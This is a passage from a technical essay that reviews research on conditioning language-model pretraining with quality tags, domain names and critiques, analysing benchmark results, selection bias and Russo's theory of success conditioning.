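|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.8 | 50.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 | 68.5 |
| MATH | 42.2 | 53.9 | 39.6 | 51.6 | 39.8 |
| HumanEval | 32.8 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| MBPP | 50.2 | 58.4 | 52.5 | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
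| ARC-Challenge | 58.1 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| RACE | 65.6 | 65.8 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 53.1 | 53.2 |

In training from scratch, the average score rose by 5.6 points, and the four mathematics and coding tests account for 88% of that gain. One would expect this pattern from tags on mathematical text and code, though the small gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro suggest some benefit elsewhere.

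The two tagged models in the continued runs have nearly equal averages, but most of the apparent gain from tagging the whole blend came from one contaminated test, GSM8K. Tagging the whole blend raised the GSM8K score by 39 points and left the MATH score where it was. Cui and colleagues point out that Dolmino contains the GSM8K training set, so tagging everything put tags on text that closely resembles the test. Over the other seven tests, the average is 49.3 without tags, 51.1 with everything tagged and 54.7 with only Crane tagged. The gain from tagging only Crane hardly changes when GSM8K is left out.

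They suggest that quality scores for general web pages are noisier, which would explain why selective tagging works better outside GSM8K. The tables give one score per setting and don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The gain of about 12 points on MATH in both kinds of run is much less likely to be chance.

The claim of 2.8 times less compute comes from another set of runs, in which Cui and colleagues continued training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics or code alone for up to 16 passes through the data. They compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same score. This ratio grows quickly once the untagged model has nearly stopped improving, because it then needs much more training to close even a small gap. The figure therefore applies to training on a limited dataset, and a developer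 with plenty of fresh text might see a smaller reduction. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained on documents preceded by finely graded quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to match a baseline trained on 100 billion, or about 1.7 times fewer.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether they could leave out the low-scoring documents. They trained models on the top level of Crane Math alone, on the top two levels, and on the top three. Adding the lower levels helped throughout, and the advantage grew with compute. The model trained on the top level alone got worse after about 10²¹ operations, or roughly 22 billion tokens, probably because it had trained on the same few documents too many times. The experiment supports keeping mediocre text, but it does not compare tagging with ordinary filtering, because every model was trained with tags.

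### Gains late in training

The 7.5-billion-parameter model was trained on little text by current standards. To test stronger models, Cui and colleagues took checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter model after 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens and continued training each on mathematics or code.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens, before further training | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
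| Continued without tags | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Continued with tags | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 18 trillion tokens, before further training | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Continued without tags | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Continued with tags | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

At 12 trillion tokens, the tagged model did best on all four tests. It also scored 65.8 on HumanEval, compared with 59.0 for the model trained on six trillion more tokens of general text. Cui and colleagues conclude that specialising earlier with tags can work better than training longer. But in their mathematics results, the 18-trillion-token model scored 92.1 and 77.6 without any specialisation, well above the tagged 12-trillion-token model.

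At 18 trillion tokens, the tagged model beat the untagged one by 9.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH, but further training on Crane Math had made both worse than the checkpoint they started from. The extra data may have been worse than what the model could already write. If so, tags could have limited the damage by letting the model learn the weaker text under a weaker label instead of learning to imitate all of it, but they would not have added any new skill.

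The clearest gain at this stage was on HumanEval, where tagged training added 11 points to the 18-trillion-token model and ordinary training on code added less than one. On MBPP, which measures a similar skill, the tagged model's score fell by 4.3 points. Averaged over the two coding tests, the tagged model gained 3.4 points over its starting checkpoint, which is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the HumanEval result alone.

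### What remains after fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7.5-billion-parameter models on three sets of example dialogues, and averaged the results over 12 tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Untagged | Tagged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples | 36.5 | 37.7 | 1.2 |
| OpenThinker, a curated set of reasoning examples | 49.2 | 50.0 | 0.8 |
| Long examples | 43.7 | 45.4 | 1.7 |
| Long examples, graded in pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 | 2.4 |

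They attribute the small gains to the fine-tuning data, which has already been heavily selected. Its documents therefore differ less in quality, which explains why tagging them adds little. But the tagged runs also began from models that had trained with tags on Dolmino, and those models had led their untagged counterpart by more than six points on average. Results on two of the tests show that fine-tuning removed most of this lead too.

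| Stage | GSM8K, untagged | GSM8K, tagged | HumanEval, untagged | HumanEval, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning (Crane tagged) | 29.7 | 41.2 | 37.2 | 50.5 |
| After general examples | 82.2 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| After OpenThinker | 86.6 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| After long examples | 84.7 | 85.9 | 58.1 | 59.8 |

The untagged model was evidently much more capable than its scores before fine-tuning suggested, and the examples brought this out at least as well as a tag did, as the odds calculation predicts for a post-trained model. The gains of 10 points or more in base models are therefore a poor guide to what a finished assistant would gain. GSM8K scores are nearly saturated after fine-tuning, which hides some differences, but HumanEval scores still had plenty of room to improve.

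The last row of the first table uses a different way of grading. When almost every document deserves a 4 or 5, separate scores carry little information, so Cui and colleagues had the judge compare documents two at a time. Each document took part in seven comparisons. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each document a strength γ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(γᵢ) / (exp(γᵢ) + exp(γⱼ))

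They ranked the documents by strength and divided the ranking into five labels, with the top 15% marked "[high]". This improved on separate grading by 0.7 points. The comparison instructions also differed from the original rubric, because they told the judge to verify the final answer, check the reasoning and prefer harder problems. The improvement may come from grading in pairs, checking correctness, or both.

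### Labels, critiques and the choice of prefix

A critique contains more information than a label because it can explain why a document is good. On Dolmino with Crane tagged, the model trained on critiques averaged 55.7, compared with 53.1 for labels. Nearly all of the difference came from GSM8K, where critiques scored 18.3 points higher. On the other seven tests, critiques averaged 55.2 and labels 54.7. When Cui and colleagues trained on mathematics or code alone, labels did better than critiques on three of the four tests. Their results give little reason to prefer critiques for performance, although critiques let a user ask for a specific quality in words.

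The comparison also favored critiques, because Cui and colleagues tested more of them than labels. They tried the five label values and reported the best. For critiques, they had a coding agent study the training annotations and write representative prefixes for every level of quality, 27 for mathematics and 23 for code. They ran all 50 on the benchmarks and reported the best one. Choosing by benchmark score inflates the reported result somewhat, and more so with 50 candidates than with five.

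The untagged model went through the same search, and its result is one of the most informative in the experiment. A well-chosen critique in the prompt raised its average from 46.8 to 49.6, although it had never trained on tagged text. MATH rose from 39.6 to 48.7 and HumanEval from 37.2 to 46.0. Without GSM8K, the seven-test averages show how much each change contributes:

| Model and prompt | Average without GSM8K |
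|---|---|
| Untagged model, no critique | 49.3 |
| Untagged model, best critique | 52.4 |
| Trained with labels, best label | 54.7 |
| Trained with critiques, best critique | 55.2 |

A prompt alone provided more than half of the gain over the plain untagged model. Conditional training still adds 2 to 3 points, but its contribution looks about twice as large when the untagged model is tested without a suitable prompt. In the runs on mathematics or code alone, however, the untagged model scored practically the same with critiques available as with labels, so no critique seems to have helped it there.

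### Why "high" was rarely the best label

If the label only controlled quality, scores would rise steadily from "[low]" to "[high]". On Dolmino they nearly did, with the eight-test average rising from 46.6 with "[low]" to 50.4, 52.2 and 53.1 with the three middle values, then falling to 51.7 with "[high]". The average with no label was 46.8. Scores followed the label less regularly after training on mathematics or code alone.

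| Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| [low] | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| [medium-low] | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| [medium] | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| [medium-high] | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| [high] | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Untagged baseline | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

In mathematics, the low label hurt performance and the upper three worked well. In code, "[medium-low]" gave the best results on both tests, while "[high]" did little better than the untagged baseline.

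The rubric explains part of this. It was written for prose, and its criteria include engaging style and clear teaching. A representative critique for the lowest level is that the text is a code snippet rather than a written document. Working code without explanations could therefore earn a low score. Cui and colleagues suspect that the judge also overrated conventional, boilerplate code.

Only about 3.5% of the code documents received the top score, so the "[high]" tag carries 4.8 bits of information and the model has few examples to learn from. According to Cui and colleagues, these documents were narrow in style and often followed templates. When prompted with "[high]", the model wrote longer MBPP programs, averaging 1,474 characters compared with 915 for "[medium-low]". It also tried more often to load libraries that the test environment lacked, and these errors ended 11.7% of its MBPP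 attempts, compared with 4.1% for "[medium-low]". The model had learned to write code that resembles highly rated code, which does not necessarily run in a bare test environment.

On MBPP, even "[low]" beat the untagged baseline by 8.9 points, and the maximum gain was 11. Most of the improvement thus came from having a label at all. Any label might help in the Dolmino runs because only Crane documents had one, so a label also indicated that the text came from a curated source. Information about the source can itself be useful. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) puts content type, language, domain and source before its training text, on the grounds that they make the following tokens easier to predict.

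The original MBPP prompt describes a function and shows an example test that calls it by name, such as find_Volume. With the "[high]" label, the Dolmino model tended to use longer, more descriptive names, such as calculate_triangular_prism_volume, and the test then failed because it called a function that didn't exist. This happened in 58% of attempts, compared with 4% without a label, and the score fell from 49.6 to 21.8. When Cui and colleagues supplied the function's first line, "[high]" scored 59.4 and no label scored 52.1. All their other MBPP results use this version.

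They regard the original failure as an artefact of the test. Among programs with the right name, 53.9% passed with the label and 50.3% without it, so the tag had not damaged the underlying coding ability. But the prompt gave the required name, and a programmer who ignored it would also have written code that doesn't work with the rest of the project. The strong pull towards a certain style made the model less likely to follow what the user had specified, and a corrected benchmark no longer measures that problem.

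### AlphaCode and tags for tested correctness

A score based on whether code works avoids many of these problems. DeepMind had used one four years earlier in AlphaCode, its competitive programming system, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). DeepMind first trained a model on 715 GB of public code, then fine-tuned it on over 13,000 competition problems with hundreds of human submissions each. On average, only 27% of the C++ submissions and 47% of the Python submissions to a problem were correct.

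The developers kept the incorrect submissions in the training data and tagged them. Each training example began with a difficulty rating, a list of topics such as "greedy" or "number theory", the programming language, and either "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION". The problem came next, and the model learned to write the submission. At test time the prompt always contained "CORRECT SOLUTION". Based on how often that tag appeared in training, it carries about 1.9 bits of information in C++ and 1.1 bits in Python, so it could multiply the success rate by at most 3.7 and 2.1 respectively.

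AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest. The next table shows the percentage of problems that a model with 1.1 billion parameters solved as the developers added tags.

| Training | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
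| With topic and difficulty tags | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| With correctness added | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |

Adding a correctness tag raised the solve rate by 3.8 points at 1,000 samples, more than half of the previous figure. At a million samples it added only 0.8 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. A tag that makes good programs more frequent reduces the number of samples needed to find one, which matters less to someone who can generate a million. Cui and colleagues measured their coding gains on single attempts, where this benefit is largest, so some of those gains might disappear for a user who can generate and test many programs.

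In the correctness step, the developers added the tag and also trained the model to classify each submission as right or wrong. The table reports only the combined effect. They also tested the trained model with different tags in the prompt. Using "INCORRECT SOLUTION" lowered the solve rate when only ten submissions counted, but not when every sample counted. Removing the tag lowered both rates, though not significantly. The tag clearly had some influence, but the classification task may account for much of the 3.8-point gain.

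Contestants don't see a problem's difficulty rating or topics during a competition, so the developers drew these tags at random for each sample. Each sample got a rating between 800 and 3,500 and one of the 50 most common combinations of topics. On one problem about prime numbers, the model succeeded 29 times when the tag was "number theory" and 9 times when it was "brute force", which shows that the tag changed the approach. With about 1,000 samples per problem, the same model solved 13.5% of problems with new random tags for each sample, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% with one random set reused for every sample of a problem.

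Varying the tag spreads the samples over many approaches, which helps because one correct program is enough to solve a problem. It also lowers each sample's chance of success, which may be why these tags reduced the solve rate at 1,000 samples and raised it slightly with more samples. The developers therefore fixed the correctness tag, because one value is always better, and varied the topic and difficulty tags, because they did not know the best value for those.

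## Testing whether the model uses the tag

A tagged model can beat an untagged one for two different reasons. It may have learned more from its training data, in which case it does better whatever the prompt contains. Or it may have learned to follow the tag, in which case it does better only when the prompt asks for quality. To tell these apart, a tester keeps the model fixed and changes only the prefix:

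1. A high tag, such as "[high]".
2. A low tag.
3. An empty tag, which means no prefix at all or the tag's markers with nothing between them.
4. An irrelevant tag of the same length as the high one, such as a random word in the same brackets.

The irrelevant tag measures the effect of having any text in that position. The untagged baseline gets the same four prompts, since it may respond to them too.

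The next table shows what the scores might look like. The numbers are invented, and the untagged baseline scores 50 with every prefix.

| Behaviour of the tagged model | High | Low | Empty | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better whatever the tag | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Obeys the tag | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Needs a tag of some kind | 50 | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| Ignores the tag | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

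Actual results show a mix of these patterns. The Dolmino model that Cui and colleagues trained with labels mostly followed them, since it did no better than the untagged baseline when the prompt had no label. In their code-only runs, however, even a "[low]" label in the prompt greatly raised the tagged model's MBPP score. None of their six prefix options was an irrelevant label, which would have shown whether the word mattered or only the brackets.

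A model that gets the same benchmark score under every tag may still be using the tag, because a high tag can change how it writes without making it correct more often, as when "[high]" produced longer programs. A tester can check this by grading the outputs with the scorer that supplied the tags. If that grade rises with the tag but the benchmark score doesn't, the model is using the tag and the developer picked the wrong score for the tags. If neither changes, the model is ignoring the tag.

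Attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one, are a poor substitute for these tests. *Beyond URLs* put each page's full web address in front of its text and found that much of the attention went to the "https" at the start, which carries no information about the page. A model trained with only that part as the tag averaged 46.6 over nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for an untagged model and 47.7 for one trained with full addresses.

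### How large a difference has to be

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

and a 95% confidence interval extends almost 8 points to either side. This covers only the luck of which problems are in the test. A second training run from a different random start would add more variation.

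Comparing two prefixes on the same problems is more precise, because only the problems where their results differ affect the gap in scores. Suppose that on HumanEval's 164 problems, the model solves 20 with the high tag that it fails with the low tag, and 12 with the low tag that it fails with the high tag. The difference is 8 problems, or 4.9 points, with a standard error of √(32 − 8²/164) / 164 = 3.4 points. A gap of 5 points can therefore easily be due to chance.

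Choosing the prefix by its test-set score biases that score upward. If six prefixes are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be too high by 1.27 standard errors on average, or about 5 points here. With 50 prefixes, it will be too high by 2.25 standard errors, or almost 9 points.

The bias is smaller when the scores are correlated, which happens if most problems are either easy under every prefix or hard under every prefix. If the correlation between the scores is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For prefixes that each solve half of the problems, 1 − ρ is twice the share of problems that only one of two prefixes solves. If that share is 20%, the best of the six scores is about 3.1 points too high.

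Giving the untagged baseline the same six choices removes most, but not all, of this bias, because a model that never trained with tags may barely react to them. If its results differ between prefixes on only 5% of the problems, its best score is 1.6 points too high, and the comparison still favours the tagged model by 1.5 points. The bias disappears if the tester chooses the prefix on one set of problems and reports the score on another.

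These problems don't explain the largest gains. Cui and colleagues' 13-point gain on HumanEval after training on Dolmino is larger than selection among six labels could produce on average, even with no correction for the baseline. But selection could explain differences of 2 or 3 points between neighbouring labels.

### Web domains as tags

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, ran several of these controls on one kind of tag. They put the domain name of each document's website before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They call this method MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). A domain name carries a good deal of information about quality, though it isn't a quality score. For example, an encyclopedia and an anonymous message board differ in quality as well as subject.

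Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. With no domain name in the prompt, it averaged 56.7 over ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 for an untagged baseline trained on the same amount of text. The baseline needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the tagged model did as well with 33% less data. This is the first pattern in the table, in which the model is better whatever the tag.

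One point is a small gain, and each model was trained only once. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues took an untagged model at 90% of its training and finished the training three times, each on a different set of documents. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.1 points. This underestimates the variation between complete training runs, because the three runs shared the first 90%. Better evidence is that tagging helped with four model sizes and three collections of web text, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points each time.

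The tag also affected the model's behavior. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable domain name for each test, such as one for a fact quiz, without trying alternatives on the test questions. These names raised the tagged model's average score by 0.5 points and the untagged model's by 0.1. They also compared the domain name of a trivia website with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, using the same tagged model and no solved examples in the prompt.

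| Domain name in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Trivia website | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia site's domain beat 4chan's by 5.1 points on average. The trivia site also resembles the tests in subject and format, so the gap may have little to do with quality. The domain of a high-quality site on an unrelated subject, such as a gardening magazine, would have been a useful control.

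Prompting with Wikipedia's domain name made the tagged model's samples less toxic, but it also had a smaller effect on the untagged model. Web pages often mention Wikipedia's address, so the untagged model's training data included it too. Without the untagged model as a control, the whole reduction would have looked like an effect of conditional training.

A tag doesn't have to mean anything to speed up training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with its own fixed random string, the average was again 56.7. Using only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", gave 56.2. They conclude that the main benefit comes from grouping related documents. They suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or that it may organise its knowledge better without learning which groups are good. In either case, a gain from tagged training doesn't show that the model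 has learned what quality is.

Without the final untagged phase, a model that saw a domain name on every document averaged 50.3 when tested without one, 5.4 points below the untagged baseline, and its ARC-Challenge score dropped from 42.7 to 28.8. This is the third pattern, in which the model needs a tag of some kind. Mixing in 10% untagged documents throughout training avoided the problem almost as well as a separate final phase, with an average of 56.4.

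### Quality scores as tags

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared web addresses with quality scores as tags. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, each scored for educational value. They tagged 90% of the documents and put an empty tag on the rest, so the models could also work without one. The next table gives the average over nine tests when the prompt contained an empty tag.

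| Tag in training | No solved examples in the prompt | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty markers on every document | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

Only web addresses sped up training. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses matched the untagged baseline's final score after 60 billion tokens. Quality scores didn't speed up training, and adding them to the web address cancelled its benefit. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule, but the model scored 46.7, the same as without tags. They suggest that different data, models or evaluation software could explain the lack of improvement. MeCo's 33% saving therefore won't necessarily carry over to another setup.

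Putting "Quality Score: 5" in the prompt of the model trained on quality scores raised its average from 46.6 to 47.0. Nearly all of the increase came from CommonsenseQA, which rose by 3.3 points, while the combined score on the other eight tests barely changed. To conclude that the model follows the tag, one would also want its scores with "Quality Score: 3" and with an irrelevant tag.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Jaggi and two colleagues asked whether the earlier tags, which rounded each score to 3, 4 or 5, had been too coarse. They multiplied the scores by ten before rounding, which gave values from 25 to 50. The average was 47.3 with these finer tags, 46.6 with the three-level tags and 46.7 without tags. The finer tags also gave the saving of 40 billion tokens mentioned earlier. The researchers conclude that tags placed before the text speed up training only if they are fine-grained.

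The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The three-level model has identical scores on all nine tests in both papers, and so does the untagged model. The papers evidently report the same two models, so the second doesn't confirm the first. The researchers repeated a training run with three random seeds only if it had beaten the untagged baseline, so the baseline and the three-level model had one run each.

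The result for coarse tags also depends on a single test. The three-level model scored 41.0 on CommonsenseQA, 4.1 points below the untagged model. Over the other eight tests, the averages are 46.9 without tags, 47.3 with three levels and 47.6 with fine scores. The apparent lack of effect could therefore be a small gain hidden by one bad result. This doesn't prove that coarse tags help, because dropping a test after seeing the results is a form of selection.

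*Beyond URLs* also tested something close to the irrelevant-tag control, but in training instead of in the prompt. The researchers put the same five new tokens in front of 90% of the sequences. Although the tokens carried no information about any document, the model averaged 47.1, achieving two thirds of the gain from fine quality scores. Attention to the tokens differed between good and bad documents, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to use them for its own estimate of quality. A developer who compares fine scores only with an untagged model would credit the scores with the whole gain, even though meaningless tokens can produce most of it.

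Two further results limit how much one can expect from better tags. Using the web address and the fine score together sped up early training, but the final result was about the same as without tags. Putting the three-level score after the document instead of before it raised the average to 47.1. A tag at the end can't influence the text before it, so this gain must come from the model learning to judge the document, which means even three levels contain information it can learn from.

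### Short prompts

In Fan and colleagues' tables, tagged models do worse when the prompt contains no examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with artificial languages, where the researchers knew exactly what each tag revealed.

The data were sequences of symbols generated from grammars with five levels of rules. At each level, the generator chose one of two sets of rules at random, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A tag listed the first choice, the first three or all five. Half of the training sequences had the tag, and the other half had neutral tokens in its place so that all prefixes had the same length.

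At test time, every model got only the neutral tokens and the start of a sequence, and had to complete it. The next table shows how often the whole sequence was grammatical.

| Choices stated by the tag in training | First 5 symbols given | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

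Given five symbols, the untagged model usually succeeded and the models with detailed tags almost always failed. Given ten or more, the tagged models caught up, and some did slightly better. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers performed near chance on the models trained with three or five choices. These models probably learned less about inferring the grammar from the first few symbols because the tag specified it in half of their training.

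Ordinary training statistics would not have revealed the problem. Without tags at test time, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well on average, because most symbols come after the point where the tagged models recover.

Unlike these tags, which determined part of the grammar exactly, a quality score determines almost nothing about a document, so the loss on real text should be much smaller. Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with this: quality tags lowered scores by 0.9 points without examples in the prompt and by 0.1 with five. Cui and colleagues also gave no examples, but they put a tag in the prompt, which supplied some of the information that a short prompt lacks. The same effect may explain their code model's low MBPP score without a label.

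### Tags in a production model

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, used tags at a far larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens of text. StepFun trained the model to predict both the tag and the text for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then kept the tag in front of the text but stopped training the model to predict it. The developers assumed that the model had learned to use the tag by then, and wanted all further training to go into the text. Gao and colleagues never trained their models to predict the tags, because doing so had made results slightly worse in early experiments. Cui and colleagues did so throughout pretraining.

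StepFun's tags describe attributes such as content type and source, not quality. To control quality, the developers sorted web pages into tiers using six scorers and discarded the two lowest tiers. The appendix on the tags gives reasons for using them but doesn't compare the model with one trained without them, so their contribution is unknown, although StepFun considered them worthwhile in an expensive training run.

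### Why coarse labels helped in one experiment and not in another

Cui and colleagues gained about six points on average with five labels, but *Beyond URLs* found no gain from three quality levels. Three of the many differences between the two experiments could explain much of the gap.

FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that scored about 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 5. A tag could therefore only distinguish good pages from very good ones, and if most pages round to 3, it would seldom give the model useful information. Finer scores worked on the same pages, which suggests that the pages still differed in useful ways and that rounding hid some of these differences. But Crane Math was also made from selected text, and coarse labels worked well there. Neither group tagged a collection both before and after filtering, which would test this directly.

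A second possible explanation for the difference is that the tag was left empty at test time. Without a tag in the prompt, the model trained with coarse tags does about as well as the untagged baseline in both experiments. Cui and colleagues found their gain only after adding a label to the prompt. When Fan and colleagues did the same, they gained 0.4 points, so the empty tag explains at most a small part of the difference.

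The choice of test subjects seems to matter most. On Dolmino, Cui and colleagues' tagged model gained 11 points on the four mathematics and coding tests and 1.4 on the four general ones. Only mathematics and code had labels, but that was not the only reason for the difference, since labelling every document raised the general average by just 1.5 points. Fan and colleagues used only general tests. Both groups used MMLU, where Cui and colleagues gained 0.4 points by labelling every document, and Fan and colleagues' tagged model with "Quality Score: 5" scored 0.3 points above the untagged one.

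The format of the tests could be part of the reason. Fan and colleagues' tests compare the probabilities of given answers, while a mathematics or coding test requires the model to write out a solution. A tag can affect a page of reasoning in many more ways than it can affect a choice between four options. The experiments also used different scorers, and the models differed fivefold in size. To find out whether the number of tag levels matters by itself, a developer could train one model on mathematical text tagged with three levels and another on the same text tagged with 26, then test both with high, low, empty and irrelevant tags.

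## Why the gains level off

Without tags, AlphaCode solved 21.9% of its competition problems by generating up to a million programs for each. Perfect conditioning on "correct" is equivalent to sampling until an answer is correct, so a model that achieved it would have solved those problems with one program each. It would also solve any other problem that the ordinary model ever solves, however rarely. The tagged model that DeepMind trained fell far short of this, solving 10.6% with 1,000 programs per problem.

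### Exact and learned conditioning

A language model has to condition one token at a time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the exact rule. If s is the text so far and a is a possible next token, then

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀ is the ordinary model and π₊ is the same model conditioned on success. V(s) is the chance that the ordinary model reaches a successful answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance once it has added the token a. Conditioning on success makes tokens more probable if they raise the chance of success and less probable if they lower it.

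Nobody can look up these chances while the model is writing. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that feedback exists only once a response is complete, so it can't guide the choice of tokens along the way. A tagged model has to learn from examples which beginnings tend to lead to good responses, and it has to predict this before writing the rest.

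Predicting success can be much harder than checking it. Suppose a model has to name a prime factor of 8,633, writes its answer digit by digit, and ordinarily guesses a two-digit prime at random. Two of the 21 two-digit primes, 89 and 97, are correct, so it succeeds 9.5% of the time. Exact conditioning on "correct" would always produce 89 or 97. To match that, a trained model must always start with an 8 or a 9, which requires factoring the number before it writes anything. Someone who draws guesses and checks each by division will find a factor after about ten tries. The tag doesn't give the model those tries, because it only adds a few tokens to the prompt and leaves the amount of computation per token about the same.

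A tag can help a model more when the model writes out its reasoning, because the tag can make it more likely to work through steps such as trying one divisor after another.

### How much one round of conditioning can add

Russo's analysis covers any process in which a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, acts until it succeeds or fails. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. How much conditioning can help depends on a quantity that he calls action-influence:

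I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a))²

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the actions the ordinary policy would take in situation s. Action-influence is zero if every action leads to the same chance of success, or if the policy always takes the same action.

Russo proves that three quantities are exactly equal in every situation:

A(s, π₊) / V(s) = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = I(s)

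The first is the relative one-step advantage. It measures how much the chance of success rises, as a fraction of V(s), if the conditioned policy chooses one action and the ordinary policy then takes over again. The second is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far conditioning has changed the policy:

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σₐ (π₊(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s)

The proof starts from the rule for π₊, which implies that π₊/π₀ − 1 = (Q − V)/V. Squaring both sides and averaging over the ordinary policy's actions gives the chi-squared divergence on the left and action-influence on the right, since V is the mean of Q. Averaging Q − V over the conditioned policy's actions gives the same quantity multiplied by V.

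It follows that exact conditioning on success can't make success less likely. When it fails to help, it does so by leaving the policy almost unchanged. Russo illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines, or "arms", that pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The ordinary policy picks each half of the time and wins 50% of its games. Of the winning games, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so the conditioned policy picks them with those probabilities. Its chance of winning is

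0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

All three quantities in the identity equal 0.0001. A policy that always chose the second arm would win 50.5% of the time, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible gain. A win is very weak evidence about which arm was better, so conditioning on it changes the policy very little.

Unlike pulling a slot machine's lever, appending a token to a text always has the same result. If the scorer is also consistent, success depends entirely on the tokens the model chose, and exact conditioning produces only successful texts. The gain at each token may be small, but these gains multiply. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right 85% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The success rate is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. Action-influence at each step is 0.15/0.85 = 0.176, and ten successive improvements of 17.6% multiply the success rate by 5.1,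 to 100%.

Errors in learning multiply in the same way. If the tagged model avoids only half of the mistakes at each step, it gets each step right 92.5% of the time and the whole solution 46% of the time. Russo also shows that, for text, a trained model's success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the trained model's extra prediction loss over a whole successful answer, in natural-log units. An extra loss of only 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, and the bound allows a shortfall of 50 percentage points. The real shortfall may be much smaller, but a low average loss per token does not rule out a large one.

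### When a stricter target selects the wrong thing

Success is often a matter of degree, so the developer has to decide what counts as "high". Russo describes a faithful way to do this when scores run from 0 to 1, which is to label each example a success with a probability equal to its score. Raising the chance of success is then the same as raising the average score, and the guarantee of no harm still holds. Most developers use a threshold instead, which can work better or much worse.

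His example has 100 arms. One arm gives an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 give an average reward of 0.5, with rewards clustered near 0 and near 1. The ordinary policy picks all arms equally often. The next table shows the calculation for a simplified version in which all 99 ordinary arms have the same reward distribution.

| What counts as success | Special arm succeeds | Ordinary arm succeeds | Special arm chosen after conditioning | Average payment |
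|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
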